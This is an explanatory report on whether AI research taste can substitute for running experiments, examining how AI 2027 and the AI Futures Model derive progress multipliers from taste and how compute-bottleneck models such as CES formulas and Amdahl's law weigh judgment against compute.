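# Testing whether AI research taste can substitute for running experiments

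## What research taste is and why experiments are scarce

Companies that build large AI models improve them mostly by trial. A researcher thinks of a change to the training process, such as a different mix of text, and trains a model with it to see whether the result is better. Research taste is skill at choosing problems, choosing and designing experiments, and drawing the right conclusions from their results. It matters to forecasts of AI progress because every training run takes time and computing power ("compute"), and a run is unnecessary if someone can predict its result. If a model could predict which training changes will work, how many runs could a laboratory skip? AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, assumes that AI systems with better taste than any human will get far more out of each experiment.

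Sceptics reply that machine learning is an empirical subject in which nobody can work out from first principles what will succeed, so somebody has to run the experiments. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* describes this intuition, then disputes a more formal version of it. Oliver Sourbut argues similarly in *You can't skip exploration* that even an inhumanly fast reasoner with all the world's existing knowledge would have to experiment to learn what nobody has yet discovered. He allows a partial exception, since a researcher with a perfect simulation of the domain could run experiments inside it, and a useful but imperfect model could partly serve the same purpose. An AI that predicts the results of training runs would be relying on such a model, and how accurate that model can become is an open question.

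### From an idea to the main training run

Researchers have plenty of ideas for training better models. According to *When Decades Become Days*, an essay on AI 2027, they struggle to predict which ones will succeed, and practitioners have compared the work to alchemy. Testing an idea takes engineering to implement it, compute to train a model with it, and more work to evaluate the result.

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model will reason better if it is trained on the hardest mathematical text late in training instead of throughout. She writes the code and tries it on a tiny model, mainly to catch bugs. Her team then trains two small models, one with the new ordering and one without, and compares their scores. If the new ordering scores higher, they repeat the comparison with larger models, because a change can help small models and do nothing for big ones. If the gain holds, the people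 who plan the company's next main training run decide whether to adopt the change. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a research supplement to AI 2027, describes a typical month similarly, with each team doing about one small run a week and using tiny runs in between for debugging. An Anthropic researcher interviewed in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* says that experiments that pass a cost-benefit test go to the people deciding the big runs, who want less uncertainty before they commit the compute.

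Coding limits the early part of this cycle, but that limit is easing. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's experiments per researcher reached their highest level in mid-August 2026 since the company began counting in January 2025. The count doesn't measure how much anyone learned from each experiment, and OpenAI cautioned that research has many potential bottlenecks, so the overall pace of progress will probably lag behind such figures.

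Suppose one research cycle takes seven days: two to write the code, four to run the experiment, and one to study the result and choose the next experiment. If coding took no time, the cycle would still take five days, making research only 1.4 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that if AI sped up coding roughly a hundredfold, waiting for experiments, analysing them and choosing the next one would take up nearly all the time.

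Compute limits the middle of the cycle, and spending figures suggest how much compute goes there. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the share of three companies' R&D compute that went into the final training runs for released models.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
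| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The remainder paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models that the companies never released, so it overstates spending on experiments. The OpenAI total is also less certain than it looks, because Epoch AI, the research organisation where Denain and Wu published, built it from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors, with projections for the last quarter. Even so, the shares are hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo and Lifland's typical month, in which most of a project's compute goes into the main run and the teams divide up what is left.

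Experiments are scarce even for companies with large budgets for them. Denain and Wu note that a company at the frontier faces many plausible directions and has to spend heavily to find out which ideas work at scale. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that checking whether an algorithm keeps its advantage in bigger models is itself expensive. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine every employee replaced by 30 digital copies thinking 30 times as fast. The interviewers concluded that compute for experiments would probably still be a bottleneck.

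More chips also cannot fully replace more time. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of experimental judgment, distinguishes serial compute, where one experiment follows another, from parallel compute, where many run at once. Researchers can run more experiments in each round with a bigger cluster, but they need more time for more rounds of learning from the results.

The team uses judgment whenever it decides whether an idea moves up a stage. If it promotes a bad idea, the company pays for a larger run that fails. Nobody finds out when the team drops a good idea, because the idea is never run.

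### The parts of research taste

Jaffe and Sherburn divide the work into implementation (writing code, debugging, running experiments) and research taste (choosing problems, choosing experiments, interpreting results). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes nearly the same distinction between engineering and research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the successor to AI 2027's forecasting model, does too. In that model, automated coding helps a project implement experiments faster, while automated taste makes it better at setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from them.

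The invented case contains all the parts of research taste. The first is problem selection, which some writers call strategic taste: somebody decided that mathematical reasoning deserved a month of a team's time ahead of, say, making the model cheaper to run. The second is experiment design. The researcher could change only the order of the text, or she could change the order and the amount together, which would tell her sooner whether the combination helps but not which change was responsible. The third is interpretation. Suppose the new ordering scores half a point higher, but two otherwise identical runs with different random starting values differ by a full point. She has then learned very little, and if she announces a success, she will base her next experiments on a difference that may be due to chance.

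Experimental taste covers designing experiments and interpreting their results on a fixed problem, but not choosing the problem. A test that supplies the problem, as TasteVal does, therefore cannot show whether a model would have picked one worth solving.

Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, defines research taste more broadly in *My research process*. He includes every research decision without an obvious right answer, such as which anomalies to pursue and how to turn messy findings into a claim that others can use. He argues that these skills belong together because getting better at one often helps with the rest. This is a mentor's observation about people, and it may not hold for language models, whose abilities are notoriously uneven.

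Researchers have expected these parts to be automated at different speeds. In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight AI researchers and engineers to break down their work. They placed prototype coding and debugging among the easier steps to automate, and high-level planning and analyzing results among the harder ones. They disagreed about detailed experiment plans, which some considered fairly formulaic. High-level planning took relatively little of their time but greatly affected whether a project was productive.

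### Why taste is harder to test than coding

A computer can grade much of a programmer's work by running the code against test cases. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that it is much harder to evaluate whether research contributes substantially to its field, and they list this among the reasons an AI that codes superbly might still fall short as a researcher.

Nanda writes that an experiment can return a result within hours or days, but feedback on whether a research idea was good can take months. Young researchers therefore get few examples to learn from, and there are few real projects with known outcomes for grading a model's judgment.

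Experiments are also noisy. Jaffe and Sherburn describe how the same experiment description can lead to different scores, because two correct implementations may differ in small ways, the calculations on the chips do not repeat exactly, and the scoring can vary. A fair examiner would repeat each run several times before marking a prediction wrong, which uses up the compute that good taste is supposed to save.

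Nanda calls papers a biased dataset because journals and authors favour results that worked. A model that learned about research from papers has seen far more ideas that succeeded than plausible ones that failed, so it has a poor basis for judging how often plausible ideas fail. Companies hold some of the missing evidence in internal records, but these don't include outcomes for ideas that a team dropped before trying them. Sourbut adds that expert taste is often implicit or proprietary, and that it goes stale as a field moves on, which happens fast in AI. A test built on research questions from two years ago may reward intuitions that no longer help.

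### Proposing, ranking and learning

Studies of research taste often don't distinguish between proposing good ideas, ranking ideas that somebody else supplies, and learning from results. Sourbut compares proposing ideas to a chef's work and ranking them to a food critic's. He treats learning separately as "modelling efficiency", meaning how much general insight a researcher draws from a given experiment. He notes that people sometimes group this with choosing informative experiments and call both "sample efficiency".

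An AI that ranks research ideas well may not be able to propose good ones, because ranking starts from a finished list. Given ten weak ideas, even a perfect ranker can only pick the best of the ten. Many ranking tests also draw their ideas from published papers, where somebody had already thought each idea good enough to carry out, while a working laboratory has to sort through half-formed ones.

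A model that is good at proposing experiments may still be bad at judging which ones will work. Suppose it suggests fifty changes, including one breakthrough, but can't identify the breakthrough. If a lab can test only five of the changes and picks them at random, it has a one in ten chance of testing the breakthrough.

Neither result shows much about learning, because most ranking tests end before any experiment finishes. A well-read judge might rank ten ideas well, then mistake a lucky run for a discovery and spend the next month pursuing it. A mediocre forecaster who interprets each result carefully can overtake that judge over twenty rounds. Contests in which an AI system does a whole project do test learning, but they test all three abilities at once, usually along with coding, so it is hard to tell which ability produced a good final score.

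Evidence about each ability separately is still useful. Sourbut observes that the same person or model need not both propose experiments and interpret them, and human organisations already divide this work. A laboratory could have its staff propose experiments and a model rank them, provided the model ranks the staff's own ideas well.

### How the studies keep score

Most numbers reported in this field are pairwise accuracies, rank correlations or R² values. To illustrate all three, suppose a lab tests four training changes after a judge has predicted how many points each would add to a benchmark score.

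| Change | Predicted gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 1 |

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the better option. Four changes make six pairs, and the judge gets only B against C wrong, so its accuracy is 5 out of 6, or 83%. Random guessing would average 50%.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the predicted order agrees with the actual order. It ranges from -1 (reversed order) to 1 (perfect match), with 0 meaning no relation. When there are no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the gap between an item's predicted and actual rank and *n* is the number of items. B and C are each one place off, so the sum of squared gaps is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

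R² measures how well the judge predicts the sizes of the gains, not only their order. It compares the judge's squared errors with the squared errors from predicting the average gain every time. The average here is 2.5, and predicting it for all four changes gives squared errors that add up to 5. The judge's add up to 2, so R² is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. R² is 0 if the judge does only as well as predicting the average, and negative if it does worse.

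These measures can differ widely. If the judge had predicted gains of 14, 13, 12 and 11, the order and the first two scores would be perfect, but R² would fall to -79. (Some papers use the name R² for the squared correlation, which ignores a constant error like this one and would be 1.) That error is tolerable if a laboratory only wants to know which change to try first, but not if it is deciding whether any of the four is worth a run.

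Two rankings with identical scores can differ in value. If the judge had misordered A and B instead of B and C, the scores would still be 83%, 0.8 and 0.6, but a laboratory with compute for a single run would choose B and gain 3 points instead of 4.

### Tests before and after the fact

A retrospective test uses work whose outcome was already available when the examiner built the test. Typically the examiner takes finished papers, removes the results and asks a model which method did better. This requires no new experiments and scales to thousands of questions, but the answers can leak. The model may have read the paper during training, and a summary written by someone who knows the result can reveal it through emphasis or detail. Using only papers that appeared after the model's training data ends keeps the model from having read them, but the summaries can still leak results, and the test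 still leaves out failures that never became papers.

In a prospective test, the judge commits to a choice before anyone has run the experiment, so a model cannot have memorised the result. Running the experiments takes compute and time, which keeps these tests small. Jaffe and Sherburn report that most dedicated evaluations of research judgment are retrospective.

Even some prospective tests compare a model's choices with experts' preferences rather than with measured outcomes. A high score on such a test means that the model agrees with the experts, but checking whether the experts were right still requires running the experiments.

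## How AI 2027 and its successor model turn judgment into speed

In AI 2027, AI systems go from automating coding to surpassing people at every cognitive task in nine months. That part of the scenario is based on a forecast by Kokotajlo and Lifland. In the forecast's later stages, the extra speed comes from better research judgment. They divide AI research into implementing experiments and selecting them, which they also call research taste. They expect AI to master implementation first, because training data is easier to get for coding than for research judgment.

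### Four milestones and their multipliers

The forecast begins when a company has a superhuman coder, and it assumes that training compute stops growing at that point. Each milestone has a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 5, a company achieves in one week what would take five weeks without that help.

| Milestone | Ability | Progress multiplier | Time to the next milestone, people alone | Median time with AI |
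|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Codes like the company's best programmer, 30 times faster, with 30 times as many copies as the company has researchers | 5 | 4 years (15% chance of none) | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Does everything the best researcher does, at the same speed and in the same numbers | 25 | 19 years | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Stands twice as far above the best researcher as the best stands above the company's median | 250 | 95 years | 0.16 years |
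| Artificial superintelligence | Has a similar lead over the best professionals at every cognitive task | 2,000 | | |

Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed how long people alone would need for each step, then simulated AI doing the same work at a rising speed. For example, they guessed that people would need 19 years to get from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher. That work would take nine months at 25 times the speed and one month at 250 times. The multiplier climbs from 25 to 250 during the step, so the step takes about 0.3 years.

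If the multiplier had stayed at 25, this step would take nine months, and the final one would take nearly four years instead of the forecast two months. The human times are also very uncertain. The 80% interval runs from 2.3 to 380 years for the 19-year estimate, and from 2.4 to a million years for the 95-year estimate. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked professional forecasters at FutureSearch for a second opinion, and the forecasters expected both of the steps they considered to take longer. Four of them gave a combined median of 0.55 years for the first step, and three gave one year for the second.

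### How far coding alone goes

Almost none of the multiplier of 5 comes from research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated it by listing what a company could do if coding were a hundred times faster.

The largest speedup comes from concentrating compute on one project. If a company today gave all its chips to its best team, many would sit idle while the team wrote code. With nearly instant coding, the team could launch its next experiment soon after the last one finished. The forecast puts this speedup at 1.5x to 3x. Running smaller experiments where possible gives another 1.2x to 2x, as does wasting less compute, for instance by catching bugs before a run or stopping a failed run early. More elaborate experiments give 1.1x to 1.5x. After a small reduction because copies of one AI share the same blind spots, the combined speedup is 5.8x, with a 90% interval of 3.4x to 10x. The forecast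 settles on 5x, which it calls "just a guess".

All of these methods use a fixed stock of chips more fully, but Kokotajlo and Lifland write that without better experiment selection, "we'd hit sharply diminishing returns due to hardware and latency bottlenecks". Latency here is the time spent waiting for each result.

Some critics think bottlenecks would rule out the later multipliers too, citing Amdahl's law, the rule that speeding up one part of a process helps little if another part stays slow. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that this holds only if researchers keep doing the same experiments. Suppose implementation takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up. An AI that chose much better experiments could still more than double progress, because each experiment would achieve more. In their view, choosing experiments that are N times as valuable multiplies progress by N, even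 if no other part of the process gets faster.

The logic is sound, but it depends on there being many experiments that are much more valuable than the ones good researchers already choose, and that someone could identify in advance. The reply to Amdahl's law doesn't establish whether such experiments exist, which is an empirical question.

### Three estimates for the superhuman researcher

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the second multiplier in three ways and got 417, 26 and 24.

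They got the 417 by multiplying the coder's 5x by seven more factors. Two of these were for better taste, with 2x to 8x for a large quantity of thinking and 1.5x to 5x for thinking of higher quality. At the geometric midpoints of their ranges, the two taste factors multiply to 11x. The 90% interval for the full estimate ran from 130 to 1,900, and they set the result aside because it felt too high. They acknowledge that the implausible result also counts against the coder's 5x, which they had estimated with the same method.

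The 26 came from a thought experiment in four steps.

| Change to the company | Multiplier | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times faster, on the same compute | 7 | Poll of six researchers, adjusted |
| The company has 30 times as many researchers | 3 | Judgment |
| Everyone is as good as the best researcher | 2.5 | Survey of eight researchers |
| All the researchers are copies with shared blind spots | 0.25 to 0.95 | Judgment |

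The figure of 7 depends on how much research slows down when compute is short, because people who work 30 times faster have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of their own time. Kokotajlo and Lifland had two informal polls on this. In one, 185 people on Twitter estimated how much faster their research would go with ten times the compute, and the median answer was between 1.2x and 2x. In the other, six AI safety researchers on Slack gave a median of 1.18x for the same increase. Only these six also estimated how fast they would work with a tenth of their compute, and their median was 60% of normal speed.

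Safety research often needs less compute than frontier research, so Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the 60% to 40%. They then extrapolated from a tenth of the compute to a thirtieth and got 22% of normal speed, which makes research about seven times faster overall. (Their formula, 0.4^(log 30 / log 10), actually comes to 26%, which would make the 7 nearly 8. That is a small error next to the adjustment from 60% to 40%.)

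The figure of 24 is based on the Forethought interviews about replacing every employee with 30 faster copies. The five researchers' estimates of the overall speedup ranged from 1.5x to 20x, with a geometric mean of about 5x. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this because about half of current progress comes from extra training compute and their multiplier covers only software. They then applied the same 2.5x for making everyone as good as the best. The interviewers had also asked for the speedup from each separate improvement, such as better prioritising or more reliable debugging. Multiplying those answers together gave an average of 14x, which would have produced a final figure of about 70 instead of 24.

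Kokotajlo and Lifland chose 25 because they trusted the last two methods more and were surprised that those methods agreed. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since both methods include the 2.5x from the same eight people. Without it, each method gives about 10, so the two methods agree on the value of more and faster researchers but don't independently check the value of better ones.

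### The survey behind 250 and 2,000

The survey of eight also determines the remaining multipliers. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone in their company were as good as the best person there rather than the median. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4x. The median answer was 6.25x, and it was 3.25x for experiment selection alone, leaving engineering skill aside.

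A real company's staff vary in ability, so replacing them all with copies of the best is a smaller change than the one in the question. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed it is half as large on a logarithmic scale, so the multiplier is the square root of 6.25, or 2.5, the figure in both methods above.

For the superintelligent researcher, AI 2027 uses the 3.25x multiplier, on the grounds that engineering would no longer limit research. The multiplier applies to each jump, meaning the distance from the median researcher to the best, and this AI is defined as two jumps above the best human. Two jumps multiply progress by 3.25², or roughly 10, which raises the earlier 25x to 250x. AI 2027 estimates that reaching superintelligence takes another 1.25 steps of that size, which would multiply progress by 10^1.25, or about 18. It reduces this to 8 to allow for diminishing returns, and 250 × 8 gives 2,000x.

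Squaring the survey result also magnifies any error in it. The same calculation gives the superintelligent researcher a multiplier of 100 if the best researchers' taste is worth 2x the median's instead of 3.25x, and 625 if it is worth 5x. Eight friends of the forecasters, answering a hypothetical question about their colleagues, can't tell which of these values is right. Kokotajlo and Lifland also cite their conversations with researchers and the very high pay of the best ones. That pay is some evidence that companies value their top researchers highly, but they are also paid for engineering, leadership and knowledge of a company's methods.

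A further assumption is that taste can keep improving long after it passes the best human. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that at the limits of intelligence, AI could be at least 1,000 times better than top humans at selecting experiments alone. They see no sharp levelling off among the best researchers, and think it would be a coincidence if the ceiling lay exactly at the best person alive today. They suggest that a thousand or a million Earths would contain someone with perhaps ten times better taste, who could make the same progress with a tenth of the experimental resources. Human minds are also a small part of the range of possible minds, and the brain has known inefficiencies, so an AI might go much further.

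They call this reasoning highly speculative and compare themselves to a caveman wading into the sea and wondering how deep it gets miles from shore. The argument gives a decent reason to expect some room above the best human, but no particular reason to prefer 1,000x to 10x. The amount of room depends on how much of an experiment's result anyone could infer from earlier experiments, and neither the spread of human talent nor the inefficiency of brains measures that.

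### The successor's equations

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind AI 2027, replaced this chain of multipliers with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), in which taste improves continuously. Taste is even more central to this model: if software alone sets off an intelligence explosion, its developers expect better taste to be the main cause. The developers also changed the definition of a superhuman AI researcher, which now only has to match the best human's taste and automate the coding, and no longer has to be 30 times faster and more numerous. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a simpler related model that leaves out superhuman taste.

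In the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the same announcement on a discussion forum, a reader who had gone through the model with its developers for about an hour summarised its equations. Two of them carry the argument about taste:

research effort = taste × experiment throughput

d*S*/d*t* = *S*^(1−β) × research effort

*S* is software efficiency, the amount of capability a company gets from each unit of training compute. The number β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. A steady research effort would keep efficiency growing at a constant percentage rate if β were zero, but at a declining percentage rate if β were above zero.

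Experiment throughput depends on both coding labour and experiment compute, and neither can fully replace the other. If a company keeps adding coders but not chips, its throughput therefore approaches a ceiling, though nobody knows how high that ceiling is. The developers' 90% interval for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research runs from 2 to 201 times. Research taste multiplies throughput, so the ceiling on coding doesn't limit the gains from better taste.

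Doubling taste therefore speeds up research more than doubling experiment compute. The model raises compute to the power 0.65, so doubling it multiplies throughput by only 1.57, even if coding isn't a bottleneck. Matching a doubling of taste would take at least 2.9 times as much experiment compute. The model gives the best researchers, at the 99.9th percentile, 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher, which is equivalent to having at least 7.5 times as much experiment compute.

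### When better taste speeds itself up

More efficient software produces a more capable AI with better taste, which then improves the software faster. But the remaining ideas also get harder to find. In the model, a simple condition determines which effect is stronger.

Capability in the model depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by *S*. With training compute fixed, effective compute doubles whenever *S* doubles. Let *m* be the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. Taste is then proportional to *S*^*m*. If experiment throughput is also constant, the second equation becomes

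d*S*/d*t* ∝ *S*^(1−β) × *S*^*m* = *S*^(1+*m*−β)

and dividing by *S* gives the percentage growth rate:

(1/*S*) × d*S*/d*t* ∝ *S*^(*m*−β)

To keep growth steady, each doubling of *S* requires 2^β times as much research effort, while the better AI supplies 2^*m* times as much taste. If *m* is greater than β, the growth rate therefore rises as software improves, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. This is a taste-only singularity. If *m* equals β, growth stays steady, and if *m* is smaller, it slows down.

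AI Futures Project tracks doublings of research speed instead of doublings of *S*. When only taste improves, research speed is proportional to *S*^*m*, and each doubling of speed takes 2^(β/*m*−1) times as long as the last. The announcement gives this ratio for the median settings as 2^((0.315/0.248)−1), or about 1.2, which has the same form as the formula derived here, with β = 0.315 and *m* = 0.248. Because the ratio is above 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, so taste alone does not produce a singularity at those settings.

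On that reading, AI taste doubles with every sixteenfold increase in effective compute, but it would have to double with every ninefold increase to reach the threshold. The gap is fairly small given how little anyone knows about either number, and in 38% of the simulations taste improves fast enough to reach the threshold.

The ratio of each doubling time to the one before has a large effect on timing. Suppose the first doubling of research speed takes a year. At AI 2027's ratio of about 0.7, ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, would take a little over three years. At the successor's median of 1.2, they would take 26 years. The developers attribute most of the difference to the successor's lower estimate of how quickly AI taste improves. Still, 17% of their simulations are at least as aggressive as AI 2027's forecast.

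The 26-year figure covers the effect of taste alone. The full model also includes growing compute and further gains from automated coding, so a fast takeoff doesn't require a taste-only singularity. According to the reader's summary, the median simulation takes five years to go from fully automated coding to superintelligence. After allowing for what the model leaves out, both lead forecasters expect a shorter period, with medians of two years for Lifland and one and a half for Kokotajlo.

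### Taste beyond the human range

The model starts by assuming that taste is lognormally distributed among people, so each standard deviation of skill multiplies the value of a researcher's choices by the same factor. The 3.7x multiplier for the best researchers spans 3.1 standard deviations, so each standard deviation multiplies that value by about 1.5.

The model places AI systems on the same scale. Each doubling of effective compute moves an AI up by a fixed number of standard deviations, and each standard deviation multiplies its taste by 1.5. The model extends this exponential growth beyond the human range. It defines a superintelligent researcher as one that is three times as far above the median as the best human. If the best human is at 3.1 standard deviations, the AI is at 9.3, and its taste is 3.7³, or about 51, times the median researcher's. To reach the earlier forecast's 1,000x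 headroom on this scale, an AI would have to be 16 standard deviations above the best human.

Nobody has measured how fast AI systems improve on this scale, so AI Futures Project estimated the rate from how quickly AI moved through the human range on various other measures. The developers also guess the starting point, by picking a coding time horizon (the length of coding task an AI can complete reliably) and judging what level of experiment selection goes with it. As a check, Kokotajlo looked up the AI's taste at the point where coding in the model runs about ten times faster. It equalled the median AI company researcher's, which he thought sounded about right.

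The reader who summarised the equations doubted the extrapolation and wrote that he had no idea whether someone nine standard deviations above the median could find research ideas 50 times better. In the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, a developer replied that the full model caps taste, so growth is slower than exponential in practice, and that an exponential is a good approximation around the human range. He cited a survey of 12 people. In their answers, the gain in taste per standard deviation was about the same between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top. The ratio of the two gains was 1.01 if the answers described 1,000 researchers and 0.95 if they described 100.

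A ratio near 1 suggests that taste does not level off among the best humans. This is useful if 12 opinions, which the developers say to take "with a huge grain of salt", are enough to show it. The ratio does not reduce the doubt about nine standard deviations. The upper limit helps more, but the developers had to guess that too.

The same reader thought the model might undervalue top researchers inside a company, because it averages taste across the people AI has not yet replaced, while the best researchers often set the direction for everyone else. The developers agreed that a different way of combining individual taste would be better, but said they had run out of time to add it. They also acknowledged that the model leaves out how human and AI taste might complement each other. Fixing these problems would mostly affect the period when people and AI systems still work together.

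Another commenter argued that researchers learn taste from experiments and must keep running them to maintain it, which is similar to Sourbut's point that taste goes stale as a field moves on. If he is right, a fixed supply of experiments would limit how fast taste could grow, making a taste-only singularity harder to achieve than the equations suggest. A different commenter argued for an opposite effect, in which automated coding lets human researchers run more experiments, get feedback sooner and develop better taste. The equations leave out both effects because they make AI taste depend on effective compute alone.

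The same commenter asked what data the developers used to estimate β, and why past rates of diminishing returns should continue once AI helps with research. The value of β matters as much as the shape of the taste curve, because if β were about a fifth lower, the median case would reach the threshold for a taste-only singularity even if AI taste improved no faster.

### What the 2026 updates changed

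The forecasters revised their predictions twice in 2026, mainly because of evidence about coding. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030 (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers.

Kokotajlo listed four reasons. The forecasters had switched to a newer version of the time horizon measurements, added results from recent models, and shortened their estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, he had also become convinced that an automated coder needs a time horizon of one year instead of three. None of these reasons involves research taste. The predicted arrival of AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task also became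 earlier by a similar amount, about a year and a half, so the time between the two milestones stayed roughly the same.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought the dates slightly closer again and added a second way to predict when an automated coder will arrive, which is to extrapolate coding uplift, or how many times more productive AI makes a company's programming. AI Futures Project cites surveys in which Anthropic's employees put their uplift at 1.25x and, seven months later, at 4x, but warns that the employees probably overestimate it. The simple extrapolation assumes that an automated coder has arrived when uplift reaches 20x, while the full model's median is 32x.

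Kokotajlo had wanted a measure like this since the December announcement, where he noted that forecasters would still have to predict separately when AI would overtake people at research taste. He guessed that taste would be improving significantly by the time AI agents sped up coding 10 or 100 times. He also expected little evidence about takeoff speeds to arrive in the following year, and thought that disputes over how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than better parameter values.

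## Why slower takeoff models give judgment less weight

Many forecasters who expect a slower takeoff agree with AI Futures Project that a shortage of compute for experiments will hold research back. They differ on whether better judgment offers a way around the shortage. Some models have no term for taste, others treat better judgment as extra labour, and a few forecasters have considered judgment directly and expect little from it. Only those few make a claim about how good judgment can get, so a model that leaves taste out isn't evidence that taste matters little.

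### Models that count automated tasks

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which splits AI research into many tasks and forecasts how the share that AI can do grows with effective compute. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the amount of research then depends on that share, on the compute for running AI workers and on the compute for experiments. *GATE* (2025), Epoch's model of AI automation across the economy, also tracks compute and the growing set of tasks that AI can perform, and neither list of inputs includes taste.

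In a model like this, choosing the next experiment can be one of the tasks. Automating it gives a company more of that work at lower cost, but doesn't make the experiments more informative than those a person would have chosen.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a newer model in which better technology lets each unit of compute do more research work and reduces the number of tasks that need a human. In this model, "capability" means the range of tasks AI can take over, not how well it chooses experiments. The paper also rules out using the model to determine when a shortage of compute for experiments would stop software progress from accelerating.

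Davidson later worked with Houlden on a model of AI that improves its own software without additional chips. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, it relies mainly on past trends in how efficiently AI systems reach a given level of performance. Human researchers' taste helped produce those trends, so the forecast includes some effect of judgment but doesn't isolate it.

Leaving taste out of a forecast doesn't necessarily delay its predicted date for human-level AI. The Full Takeoff Model originally predicted 2040, but newer data on compute and algorithms moves its median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's median is 2034. The omission matters more for what happens after human-level AI arrives, when AI Futures Project expects better taste to supply most of the acceleration.

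### Where taste enters the equation

Economists often describe production with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. Applied to AI research, it is

*Y* = (α*K*^ρ + (1 − α)*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

*Y* is the speed of software progress, *K* is experiment compute and *L* is labour, meaning the thinking and coding done by people or AI systems. The weight α sets the relative importance of compute and labour, and the exponent ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. When ρ is below zero and compute is fixed, there is a limit to how fast a company can progress, however much labour it adds.

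Take equal weights and an exponent of −1. The formula becomes

1/*Y* = 0.5/*K* + 0.5/*L*

which is Amdahl's law again. Half the time for each unit of progress goes on experiments and half on labour. With *K* = *L* = 1, output is 1. Unlimited labour removes the second half of the time and leaves the first, so output rises only to 2.

Suppose an AI has 3.25 times the taste of the staff it replaces, which is the ratio between the best and median researchers in AI 2027's survey. The benefit depends on whether taste counts as labour or multiplies the value of every experiment.

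| Labour (compute fixed at 1) | Output without better taste | Better taste counted as labour | Better taste multiplying the value of experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.53 | 3.25 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.94 | 5.91 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1.99 | 6.44 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 2 | 6.5 |

If taste counts as labour, the ceiling stays at 2, and a company with plenty of labour gains almost nothing from better taste. If taste multiplies the value of experiments, the ceiling rises to 6.5. In the last column, taste multiplies total output, as it does in AI Futures Project's model. Multiplying only *K* would give the same ceiling, but a company with little labour would gain less because the labour shortage would still limit its output.

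Both treatments are reasonable, because judgment can save labour and can also make chips more productive. It saves labour when a researcher settles on the same experiment in one day instead of three, and it makes chips more productive when a researcher finds an experiment that yields three times the progress on the same hardware. The cases overlap, because a large enough staff might find the better experiment by thinking for longer. The right formula depends on whether better choices still speed up progress after extra thinking of the ordinary kind has stopped helping.

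How taste enters the formula matters even without a ceiling. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses a formula that gives compute an exponent of about two thirds, according to an automatically generated summary posted with it. That leaves about one third for labour, so doubling labour raises research input by only about 26%. According to the summary, this cuts the returns to research roughly threefold, making them too low for software progress to keep accelerating on its own. Doubling taste would also raise research input by about 26% if taste counted as labour, but would double it if taste multiplied the value of every experiment.

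### How easily labour replaces compute

With equal weights, the ceiling is 2^(−1/ρ), which rises steeply as ρ approaches zero. It is about 6 when ρ is −0.4, 32 when ρ is −0.2, and 1,024 when ρ is −0.1. Epoch has argued for a low ceiling by analogy with American manufacturing, where one estimate of how easily labour and capital replace each other corresponds to a ρ of −0.4. If that value held for AI research and taste counted as labour, AI 2027's multipliers of 25 and 250 would both be impossible. If taste instead multiplied the value of experiments, a multiplier of 250 would require taste about 44 times as good as today's.

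In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a reply to Epoch, Davidson points out that such estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while AI could increase research labour by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also describe adding workers, not making them smarter or faster. AI researchers can also test an idea on a small model first, which has no equivalent in a washing machine factory. Davidson thinks a ceiling below 10 is implausible, given how much abundant researchers could do with the same chips, and puts the most likely exponent between −0.2 and 0.

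He considers the difference within that range minor until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But even at a thousandfold increase, the formula gives a speedup of about 10 at −0.2 and 32 at zero.

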